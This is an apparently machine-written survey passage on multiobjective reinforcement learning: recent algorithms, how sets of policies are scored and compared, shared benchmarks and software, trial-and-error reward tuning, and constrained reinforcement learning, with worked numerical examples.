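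After one million steps, Momba's hypervolume across seven tasks combined was about 132% higher than CAPQL's and 35% higher than that of prediction-guided search. Momba matched the final result of prediction-guided search in 100,000 steps instead of 48 million on a four-legged robot, and in 200,000 instead of 120 million on a humanoid robot. Most of the gain came from predicting the spread, and making CAPQL's old network larger didn't help. But Momba's network has about 2.5 million parameters and CAPQL's about 260,000, so each step can take longer. Six of the seven tasks have two objectives and the other has three, so the results provide little evidence about problems with more objectives.

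Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, train a few policies and divide the experience among them. After each run, the method estimates which policy would score best on that run under the current weights, and only that policy learns from it. A policy learning to save energy then doesn't have to learn from runs that suit a fast policy.

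They also calculated how much conflict between objectives should slow learning down. Suppose that mixtures of $K$ basic policies can reproduce the best behaviour for any weights. The agent's regret, the total score it loses over $T$ runs by not yet acting optimally, then grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{(1 + \Gamma)\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic terms and factors for the length of a run and the difficulty of exploring. $\Gamma$ measures how differently the basic policies behave. It is 0 if they all visit the same states and take the same actions, and it can't exceed $K - 1$. With three basic policies, conflict therefore multiplies this part of the regret by at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, however many weight settings users might ask for.

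The calculation assumes that a few policies are enough, which is only roughly true of their hopping robot. The average error in reproducing the best behaviour fell from 0.443 with three basic policies to 0.231 with fifteen, so even fifteen left a sizeable gap. Small ensembles still did well in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried two to five policies on three robots. Three policies worked best on two of the robots and five on the other, where more might have been better still. Dividing the experience sensibly mattered more than having several policies. Hypervolume was 63% higher on one robot and 12% to 17% higher on the others than with the same number of policies and random assignment. On Fruit-Tree, a test problem with many branching paths, the method found 64 solutions, while Pareto Q-learning found 34 and envelope Q-learning found 30.

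Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, started from methods that prepare an agent for any reward function at all. The agent learns two networks. One, $\mathbf{B}$, turns a reward function $R$ into a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, by averaging over the agent's past experience. The other, $\mathbf{F}$, uses that list to estimate how good each action is:

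$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,R(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{z}$$

To get a policy for new weights, the user puts the weighted reward into the first formula, and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$. The original method did badly on multiobjective tasks, probably because it trained for rewards that no user would choose. Chen and colleagues fixed this by focusing its training on weighted sums of the actual objectives.

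The new method's network trained for three million steps on tasks with up to five objectives. An expert agent trained for a single set of weights got the same amount of experience, although equal experience doesn't imply equal skill. Two rival networks that also take the weights as input, PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, did well with two objectives but fell behind with three and five, while the new method kept its lead. Training on only a few weight settings (each objective alone, and all of them equally) did little harm to the new method but made both rivals clearly worse.

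### Does computing the set once pay off?

The usual reply to complaints about the amount of computation, as in the transport example, is that a user has to compute the set only once. If training the whole set takes $C$ units of computation and training one policy takes $c$, training the set takes less computation than training a separate policy for each trade-off as soon as the user needs more than $C/c$ different trade-offs.

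The robot experiments allow a rough comparison between computing a whole set of policies and retraining whenever preferences change, although they come from different laboratories. If a single policy takes three million steps, as Chen and colleagues' expert did, then prediction-guided search, at 12 to 120 million steps, starts to save steps after 4 to 40 changes of preference. A method that covers all weights in one to three million steps saves steps by the second trade-off. On these tasks, the argument that computing a whole set reduces total training was doubtful in 2020 and is now fairly convincing.

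However, the old policy is often a good starting point for training on the new weights, so the single-policy approach takes less computation than the formula suggests. The set of policies is also only good for the environment in which the agent learned it. A bus operator who has a policy for every price of pollution credits has to compute all of them again when the city closes a bridge. If the roads change more often than the prices, the operator is better off retraining one policy each time.

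Users sometimes discover a new objective too, like the pollution around the school, and most precomputed sets don't cover it. Chen and colleagues' method can help. They trained an agent on a hopping robot with two objectives. Without retraining, it performed well on versions with three and four objectives, which added goals such as jumping height. The new objectives concerned things the robot had already experienced, so the method might not work for something the agent had never encountered.

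The formula does not account for how quickly the user needs an answer. If the price of credits changes at 8 a.m. and the buses leave at 9, a precomputed set of policies may be worth having even if it takes ten times as much computation.

Most researchers don't benefit from computing a whole set of policies once, because a standard test problem has a fixed reward. They need one policy and will never change the weights, so a set would take extra computation and improve nothing they report. This lack of benefit probably explains more of the neglect than the extra computation by itself, but that is an inference from how researchers test their methods, and nobody seems to have asked them. The extra computation has been measured, at least for simulated robots, but only multi-policy methods require it, so it can't explain why researchers also neglect vector rewards when the trade-off is known and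 one policy is enough.

The amount of computation hasn't stopped researchers in multiobjective optimisation from finding whole Pareto fronts, perhaps because many of them use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions even when there is only one objective, so spreading the population along a front adds fairly little work. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves a single policy, so each additional policy requires more computation.

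## Why results are hard to measure and compare

Researchers can easily tell how good a policy is on a standard task with a fixed reward, a measurement Teoh and colleagues call "straightforward". A chess program wins or loses, an Atari game displays a score, and a simulated robot collects a total reward. If a new method scores higher than the old one on the same task, most readers will accept it as an improvement. But a multi-policy method returns a set of vectors, and someone has to decide what makes one set better than another.

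Hayes and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly developed their algorithms on board games and video games, which have a single objective by nature. The standard robot tasks also produce one score, because their rewards are fixed sums. In Hopper, the task for the one-legged robot, the reward for each step is

$$r = 1.5\,v + 0.001\,c + h$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $c$ is the control cost (a negative number) and $h$ is a bonus for not falling over. Such weights are partly a matter of taste. When Teoh and colleagues adapted a similar task for a humanoid robot, they cut the bonus for staying upright from 5 to 2 because it swamped the other objectives. But researchers who use the standard Hopper task all use the same weights, so their scores are comparable whether or not the weights are good ones.

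OpenAI released Gym, a shared library of tasks like these, in 2016. Its successor, Gymnasium, has had millions of downloads and is now the standard library for reinforcement learning research, according to *MOMAland* (2024).

Comparisons between reinforcement learning methods can be unfair even when a single number measures each method's performance. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Felten, Alegre and colleagues, points to papers that claim success after too few training runs, rival methods that nobody tuned properly, and 37 coding details that one popular algorithm needs to perform at its best. Multiobjective researchers have all these problems and must also choose how to measure performance.

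### Scoring a set of policies

The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a reference point:

$$\text{HV}(S, \mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}) = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi \in S} \big[\mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}},\, \mathbf{V}^\pi\big]\Big)$$

With two objectives, we measure hypervolume by drawing a rectangle from a reference point to each policy's results and finding the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

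The main alternative is expected utility. It supposes that each user picks the policy they like best from the set $S$, and averages the resulting utility over the users we expect to have:

$$\text{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)\Big]$$

Suppose that method 1 returns one policy, with value (6, 6), and method 2 returns two, with values (10, 1) and (1, 10). Measured from the reference point (0, 0), method 1 covers a square of area 36. Method 2 covers two 10-by-1 strips that overlap in one square unit, so its area is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, and method 1 ranks well ahead.

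If the reference point moves to (−10, −10), Method 1 covers 16 × 16 = 256. Method 2 covers two rectangles of 20 by 11 that overlap in a square of 11 by 11, for a total of 220 + 220 − 121 = 319. Method 2 now wins, although neither method's policies have changed. The ranking reverses once the reference point is lower than about (−2.1, −2.1).

Expected utility requires no reference point, but it does require a guess about how users value the objectives. If every user scores policies by a weighted sum, and every weight $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, method 1 always scores 6. Method 2 scores the larger of $1 + 9w$ and $10 - 9w$, which averages 7.75. Method 1 is better only for users whose $w$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. A shoe seller who needs pairs would still choose method 1, because it delivers six pairs and each of method 2's policies delivers one.

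Researchers also use measures that compare a set of policies with the best front available, which in the table below consists of all three policies. The largest utility loss is the most that any user whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives would lose by choosing from only one method's policies. The ε-indicator is the smallest ε for which the set is an ε-approximate front.

| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 | Better method |
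|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | 256 | 319 | 2 |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | 6 | 7.75 | 2 |
| Largest utility loss (lower is better) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ε-indicator (lower is better) | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The usual convention for choosing the reference point doesn't settle the matter. Felten and colleagues say that researchers typically use an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective, such as the worst reward for one step divided by $1 - \gamma$. If the worst reward is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, that gives −100. With a reference point so far away, hypervolume tends to favour sets with extreme policies, so it favours method 2.

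Hayes and colleagues also object that hypervolume values don't correspond to anything a user cares about, and that a policy nobody wants can increase hypervolume a lot. In the earlier example with A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), A and B together cover no area from (0, 0). Adding C raises the hypervolume to 16, yet no user whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives would choose C. Hayes and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated dam, which had to supply water without flooding the land upstream. At one point in training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%.

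They therefore recommend measures based on utility. Teoh and colleagues mostly used a form of hypervolume instead, because they saw no meaningful way to say what the users of a test problem would want. Peter Vamplew co-authored both papers, so even one researcher's publications differ on the best measure. Felten and colleagues found no consensus in the field, and their software calculates all the common measures. The command-line tool for *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a public collection of training records, can plot several measures at once, and the example of this feature uses multiobjective algorithms.

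The vectors are also estimates, and Hayes and colleagues warn that an algorithm's own estimates can be noisy or biased. They advise researchers to test every policy in the set separately before anyone chooses one, so a set of twenty policies needs twenty evaluations, while a scalar method needs one.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The submarine task, usually called Deep Sea Treasure, is one of the field's most common test problems. Vamplew and colleagues included it in a 2011 paper that proposed standard ways to evaluate multiobjective algorithms and a small suite of problems with known Pareto fronts. Knowing the front lets researchers count how many of the correct solutions a method finds.

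*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) shows how simple the task is. The submarine can reach only 60 squares and has four possible moves, so Q-learning needs a table of just 240 entries. Nothing in the task is random. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a robot, or on any problem that requires a neural network.

Researchers also use different versions of Deep Sea Treasure. Cassimon and colleagues found at least three sets of treasure values in the literature, including one from 2016 that removes the hollows from the front. This matters a great deal when someone tests a weighted sum, which misses any treasure in a hollow. Two papers could correctly report opposite results for weighted sums because they used different versions. The 2011 paper also linked to a list of test problems, but the link no longer worked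 by 2021.

Cassimon and colleagues proposed a harder version of Deep Sea Treasure with fuel as a third objective. The submarine accelerates and coasts instead of moving one square at a time, which gives up to 355,740 combinations of states and actions. These changes make the Pareto front less obvious. In the original, a submarine that never finds a treasure is always dominated by one that does, but in the new version at least one run that ends without treasure is on the front, presumably because a submarine that stays still burns no fuel. A quirk of the new version is that the submarine can stop without burning fuel by crashing into something.

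Hayes and colleagues list about twenty test problems in their guide. The Pareto front is known for the simple problems but not for any of the robot tasks with continuous actions. For those, researchers usually build a reference front from the best results of every method they tried, so a method's score can change when somebody adds another method to the comparison. More realistic problems would help, but they can be hard to build. Modeling traffic lights that balance travel time, emissions and comfort would require data from drivers, traffic authorities and car manufacturers, and much of it isn't public.

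### Shared software

Researchers working on single-reward methods had Gym from 2016. The nearest multiobjective equivalent was MORL-Glue, released in 2017, which few people adopted. According to Felten and colleagues, it was written in Java and handled only tabular problems, while most of the field had moved to Python and neural networks. Some researchers published their own code but often didn't maintain it, so anyone comparing a new method with older ones might first have to get several abandoned programs working.

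In 2023 Felten and colleagues released two libraries to fix this. MO-Gymnasium contains more than 20 test problems and works like Gymnasium, except that each step returns a vector of rewards. Each problem has a version number that changes whenever an edit might affect the results, which should prevent the confusion over treasure values. MORL-Baselines contains more than ten algorithms that run on these problems. Felten and colleagues also published the results of training the algorithms, which took about three months of computing, so that other researchers wouldn't need to repeat the training.

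Their results show how the choice of measure affects a comparison. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, two versions of GPI-LS had the best hypervolume and expected utility. Prediction-guided search and CAPQL did better on sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front. Prediction-guided search looked poor on half-cheetah, where they measured training in steps, but did well on the hopping robot, where they measured it in minutes. In a thesis the following year, Felten used two fronts that cross to illustrate the general problem that "there is no best algorithm".

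Felten also wrote that these tools had become the standard in the field. He was describing his own software, but others have adopted it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* used both libraries, and Teoh and colleagues built their benchmark on them.

The software is still slow. MO-Gymnasium runs its simulations on ordinary processors, while neural networks usually train on graphics processors, and moving data between the two takes time. *MO-Playground*, from March 2026, avoids this by running robot simulations on graphics processors too. Speed also matters to researchers from multiobjective optimisation who might try their evolutionary algorithms on these problems. *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025) identifies the time needed to evaluate each policy as the main obstacle.

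The late arrival of good software probably discouraged some newcomers, but it is unlikely to explain most of the neglect. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got its widely used library, PettingZoo, only in 2021, two years before the multiobjective tools, yet that field is far larger.

### A benchmark for unfamiliar environments

Teoh and colleagues built a benchmark of six tasks to test generalisation. Each task has settings that change from one episode to the next. For example, a hopping robot may have a heavier leg or a slippery floor, and a moon lander may face stronger gravity or wind. They trained eight multiobjective algorithms on randomly chosen settings, with five runs for each, then tested the algorithms on a fixed selection of them. The evaluations took more than 1,700 days of computing.

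Raw hypervolume was a poor way to combine the results, because environments with larger rewards would dominate the average. Teoh and colleagues therefore rescaled each objective so that the best known front runs from 0 to 1, and divided the agent's hypervolume by that of the best front:

$$\text{NHGR} = \frac{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{agent's front})}{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{best known front})}$$

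A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as the best known front in that environment. The best algorithm on each task fell well short of this:

| Task | Objectives | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 4 | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 3 | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 2 | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 2 | 0.37 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 3 | 0.07 |

The new measure removes the arbitrary reference point but introduces another bias. In the example where method 1 finds (6, 6) and method 2 finds (10, 1) and (1, 10), rescaling turns method 2's policies into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cover no area. Method 1 therefore gets a perfect 1 and method 2 gets 0, although method 2 would give most users with weighted-sum preferences a better policy. The effect is this extreme only because the front has three policies. Teoh and colleagues report four measures and say they don't mean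 to prescribe a single one.

On four of the six tasks, the same algorithm had the highest average on all four measures. On the humanoid robot, CAPQL had the largest hypervolume, but a decomposition method led on the other three measures. On Super Mario Bros., envelope Q-learning led on some measures and GPI-LS on others. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. So the choice of measure can change which algorithm ranks first, but on this evidence it does so less often than the worked example might suggest.

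Teoh and colleagues also compared the multiobjective agents in a way that a single-reward researcher would recognise, by scoring them on the ordinary Hopper reward against soft actor-critic, a scalar algorithm trained on that reward. Several multiobjective agents beat it by a large margin in all six test environments. On the normal floor, one of them did best with a policy that gave speed a weight of 0.84. On the slippery floor, its best policy gave only 0.52 to speed and 0.40 to keeping the body high, so the robot stayed upright. The scalar agent had learned one way of moving, and it fell when conditions were bad.

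The result is striking, but the comparison favored the multiobjective agents. For each environment, Teoh and colleagues recorded the best score achieved by any policy on the agent's front. They gave the scalar agent the same number of attempts, but it used the same policy each time. A fairer comparison would have used several scalar agents trained with different weights on the objectives. The experiment still shows that having several policies to choose from is valuable when conditions vary, and it measures this with a single number that anyone can compare.

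### Do benchmarks steer research?

If researchers earn recognition by beating known scores, they will tend to work on problems that have scores to beat. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method has to suit the accepted benchmarks before the community will regard it as good, and that this can hold back whole classes of methods.

They measured only how much rankings depend on the choice of tasks. They compared the results of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the order of the top three changed even more often. This is good evidence that a benchmark's designers influence which model wins, but it doesn't show that researchers abandon a topic because it lacks a benchmark.

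Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may fall out of use if its measures are inconvenient or tedious, which would fit the multiobjective case well. They also say that reinforcement learning researchers have more freedom than most to choose their own tasks and criteria, and can end up choosing tests that suit their methods. In multiobjective work, researchers can also choose the measure and the reference point, so a sceptical reviewer has good reason to ask whether a reported improvement would hold under different choices.

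In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used a statistical model to sort a large archive of AI preprints by topic. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers, had more influence, and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing. Klinger and colleagues also discuss how an early lead can attract investment and lock a field into one design. However, they measured topics, not benchmarks, and did not examine multiobjective learning separately.

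Applying either study to multiobjective reinforcement learning is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came from games with a single score. But scalar rewards were the norm long before Gym appeared, so shared benchmarks may have reinforced the imbalance but can't have created it.

The lack of a correct measure can't fully explain why multiobjective reinforcement learning has received less attention. Language researchers average the scores on SuperGLUE's eight tasks, even though improving on one task could mean doing worse on another. It was enough that everybody combined the scores in the same way, whether or not that way was correct. Multiobjective optimisation has flourished even though its fronts also cross and it uses many of the same measures. Its researchers had standard suites of test problems by 2001, around the time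 their field began to grow quickly, although the timing alone doesn't show that the suites caused the growth.

The difficulty also applies only to sets of policies. If the user's utility function is known, a researcher can apply it to a single policy's result and get one number, as easily as with a scalar reward. Single-policy methods do not have this measurement problem, but they have not become popular either.

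## How practitioners manage several objectives without multiobjective methods

Someone who needs only one policy can train an agent on a scalar reward, see how it behaves, and change the reward if the behaviour is wrong. If that usually works well enough, few people will look for a multiobjective method, and the field could stay small without anyone having rejected it.

### Adjusting the reward until the behaviour is acceptable

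Hayes and colleagues describe the usual routine for training an agent to manage a reservoir. An engineer gives the agent points for generating power, subtracts points when farmers get too little water, and subtracts many more for a flood. The engineer then trains the agent and checks its behaviour. If there are too many floods, the engineer raises the penalty and trains again, until the behaviour is acceptable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 paper on automating this work, mentions the routine's joke name, "graduate student descent", a pun on the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

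Practitioners commonly design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports on researchers who train self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily. Both samples are small, and three researchers worked on both papers.

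However, people tune rewards both to set a trade-off, such as between generating power and preventing floods, and to help the agent learn. For example, a robot that earns a point only for opening a door may never open it by chance, so its designer adds points for touching the handle. Multiobjective methods are mainly an alternative to the first kind of tuning, so the 92% figure overstates how often tuning substitutes for them.

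### Five complaints

Hayes and colleagues argue that tuning a single reward to balance several objectives is a semi-blind search and leaves engineers making decisions that belong to other people. They also argue that it makes the agent's choices hard to explain, can't handle every kind of preference, and requires retraining the agent when preferences change.

The last two complaints are correct, but they don't affect every user. Someone whose preferences are close to a weighted sum loses little by using one, and someone whose preferences rarely change seldom has to retrain.

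A single score also makes mistakes hard to explain, because a −3 could mean a late bus or an injured cyclist. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot smashes a vase because swerving would have made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. If the robot can report that figure, its owner can decide whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

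Predicting each term of the reward separately is useful, but it doesn't require a multiobjective way of choosing actions. A designer can train the agent on the total reward and have it also learn a separate prediction for each term. Booth and colleagues suggest that explanations based on the separate terms could also help designers find mistakes in their rewards.

The complaint about who decides the trade-offs is strongest for public projects such as the reservoir, where the engineer has to guess what a government wants. Even an engineer who knew that would have trouble choosing the weights, since doubling the weight on power needn't double the power generated. The complaint is weaker in a laboratory, where the researcher who picks the weights is usually also the person who has to be satisfied with the result.

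The remaining claim is that tuning is semi-blind and can stop at an acceptable policy far from the best one. Hayes and colleagues support this claim with the two wet-clutch studies mentioned earlier.

### The clutch studies

A wet clutch connects the engine to the wheels in tractors and other heavy vehicles. A piston presses two sets of oil-covered plates together. If the piston moves faster, the clutch engages sooner but with more of a jerk.

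Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, an early paper from the same group, put both aims into one return:

$$R = \gamma^t\,\frac{c}{v + c}$$

Here $t$ is the time until the clutch engages, $v$ is the speed of the piston at that moment, and $c$ is a constant, 0.001. The fraction is larger for a slower piston, and the discount factor $\gamma$ penalises delay, so $\gamma$ acts as the weight between the two aims, though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose one policy engages after 1 second at a speed of 0.001, and another after 2 seconds at 0.0005. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.17. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they score 0.45 and 0.54, so the second policy is now better. Gagliolo and colleagues tried some higher values, then settled on 0.5 as a good compromise.

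In *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning* (2012), Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a controller on an approximate model of the clutch, then improved it on the real machine using a different reward based on the torque lost during engagement. In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods* (2013), Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues compared several formulas for combining the objectives and used a simple search to explore the settings of each. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of the resulting policies were better than those of 2012.

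This supports the complaint, because Van Vaerenbergh and Ann Nowé worked on both studies and knew the machine well, yet the first study missed better policies. But Brys and colleagues still combined the objectives into one number and used a single-objective algorithm each time. They improved on the first study by searching the possible trade-offs systematically, which anyone with a scalar method and enough computing time can do. The same group also tried a true multi-policy search on a simulated clutch, in *Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*.

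The clutch is also an unusually simple decision problem. In the early paper, the agent chose the shape of one control signal before each engagement and made no further decisions. Reinforcement learning would have to replace an even simpler method. According to *Automatic robust controller synthesis*, a thesis from Delft, manufacturers use a basic control signal that an operator tunes by hand and readjusts as the clutch wears.

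### How well experts tune

Booth and colleagues tested the routine on a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and found that a reward that worked well with one setting of the learning algorithm often worked badly with another. With one reward, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger during training when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99. The rankings of all the rewards under these two settings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anyone who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then compares algorithms on it therefore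 gives the first an unfair advantage.

They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. The participants tried four different rewards on average. A reward counted as correct if an agent that maximised it would also do as well as possible at the real task. By this standard, 83% of the final rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct at least for adjacent corners, 15 had discarded another that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

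Most participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and scored them in that order. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The agent then gets 0.3 points for every step it stands at the water and drinks, so the best policy is never to go and eat.

The results suggest that people are poor at tuning even when the task is tiny. They are weaker evidence about trade-offs, because the task had only one real objective. The participants forgot that rewards add up over time, and a designer who writes a vector reward can make the same mistake in every entry. The simplest reward, a point for each step without hunger, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added something to it.

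### Crashing or staying parked

Driving has many objectives, including progress, safety, fuel use, obeying the law and passenger comfort. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training cars to drive and examined ten in detail. Nine of these gave enough information to calculate the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

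For a more demanding test, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $p$ is the chance of arriving safely, the two choices are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose that arriving is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and crashing −90. Then $p$ is 0.9, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in ten ends in a crash. To limit crashes to one trip in a million, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16-year-old. By a rough estimate, even the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

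The designers surely didn't want these trade-offs. But with a very large crash penalty, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. In most of the papers that Knox and colleagues checked, the designers also judged their finished policies by other measures, so they were probably treating the reward as a training aid and not as a statement of how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues found no cars driving in circles to collect points, a known failure elsewhere, and suggest that designers had removed such behaviour through trial and error. Trial and error works on faults that a designer can see in a few test drives, but a few drives won't reveal a badly chosen rate of rare crashes.

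Separate rewards would at least have made the crash rate visible during training, but someone would still have had to decide what rate was acceptable. Knox and colleagues point out that many of their checks also apply to the utility function that a user must choose after multiobjective training. One of the 19 papers had "multi-objective" in its title, and it too rewarded rules of thumb for good driving as well as the results that matter.

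Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the objectives in money. The US Department of Transportation already puts a monetary value on preventing one death, which was $11.6 million in 2020. If every outcome had a price, the designer could add the objectives up without tuning weights and would not need a vector reward.

### Automating the routine

Researchers have recently tried mostly to improve reward tuning rather than replace it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviour. People other than the engineer can use this score to object to a reward, provided they report their preferences accurately. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them.

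Language models can also do the tuning. In Eureka, a model writes eight reward functions, a standard algorithm trains a robot on each, and the model revises the best one after seeing how each of its terms changed during training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best reward led to 89% success and the worst to none. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, compares six such methods and tests 30 possible improvements, of which only four clearly helped. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the models mainly adjusted the weights. Automation removes much of the labour, which was one reason to try multiobjective methods, but it keeps the restriction to weighted sums.

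It is also still restricted to one score. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A second measure, designed to reflect what patients would want, gave the same behaviour a poor score. On the humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but two of the researchers rated the movements of all nine as unnatural. Other people would probably agree, since the robots flailed during a walking task.

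### Setting limits instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning is a more principled substitute. The designer picks one reward to maximise and sets a limit on each of the other objectives. With one limit, $d$, on a cost such as energy use, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \leq d$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected return and $V_c^\pi$ the expected cost. The standard approach combines the two into a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

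$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,\big(V_c^\pi - d\big), \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

The agent looks for a policy that makes $L$ large. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary weighted sum in which each unit of cost takes away $\lambda$ points. The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda$, the multiplier, according to whether the policy kept to the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c^\pi - d)\big)$$

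where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, much as an engineer would change it by hand.

The taxi in the earlier example earns 5 and uses 10 units of energy on a day in the city, and earns 8 and uses 14 on a day at the airport. Suppose it has to work every day and may use at most 12 units a day on average. With $\lambda = 0$ the airport is better, but it puts the taxi 2 units over the limit. If $\eta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ rises to 0.2, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8 the city scores $5 - 8 = -3$ and the airport $8 - 11.2 = -3.2$, so the taxi switches to the city. Now it is 2 units under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.6 and the taxi returns to the airport. From then on it alternates between the two, using 12 units and earning 6.5 a day on average.

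An engineer tuning the weight by hand would see 14 units at a weight of 0.7 and 10 units at 0.8, and might conclude that 12 was impossible. Automatic tuning does better, but only if someone keeps both policies and alternates between them, because the policy the agent has when training stops will either break the limit or leave part of it unused.

Limits suit objectives that already have them, such as a legal cap on emissions or the capacity of a battery. People also understand limits more easily than weights. The taxi's owner can understand "at most 12 units a day", but probably not "0.75 points per unit". Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using constraints to specify behaviour directly, with a signal that is 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise. The signal's average is the share of steps on which the event happens, so a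 designer can require that share to be below 1% without working out a penalty. Self-adjusting penalties could also help with the cars that stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it as the driving improves, and a multiplier does something similar without a schedule.

But someone still has to choose the limit, and the method shows only the effect of small changes to it. In the taxi example, raising the limit from 12 units to 13 lets the taxi spend three days in four at the airport and earn 7.25, which is 0.75 more. This increase equals the value of $\lambda$ at which the city and the airport tie, so the multiplier gives the earnings gained or lost per unit when the limit changes slightly. It doesn't show that raising the limit beyond 14 units gains nothing. If the taxi has to work every day, it can't meet a limit below 10, and $\lambda$ would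 rise forever. To see the whole trade-off, the owner would have to solve the problem again for many different limits, which is one way of computing a Pareto front.

Constraints also give the agent no credit for doing better than required. A reservoir that just meets its flood limit is rated the same as one with half the flood risk, if both produce the same power. A limit therefore misrepresents the preferences of an operator who would give up a little power for much more safety.

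In the conference titles counted earlier, words such as "safe" and "constrained" were about four times as common as "multi-objective", which suggests that many researchers treat a second objective as a constraint. Researchers have also used such constraints to limit harmful answers from language models.

### Why reservoirs are different

In reservoir management, people want a set of trade-offs because the water serves groups with conflicting needs. Farmers downstream need water in summer, so the operator has to store it in winter and spring. People on the shore want the lake kept within a certain range, because a fuller lake is more likely to flood them. Others care about electricity or navigation. Hayes and colleagues call multiobjective analysis "a fundamental tool" for the operator and for the representatives of these groups. In 2013, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli published a reinforcement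 learning method in a water resources journal for approximating a reservoir's whole Pareto front in a single run. This is evidence about research and planning, though, and doesn't show how many operators choose from a set of trade-offs.

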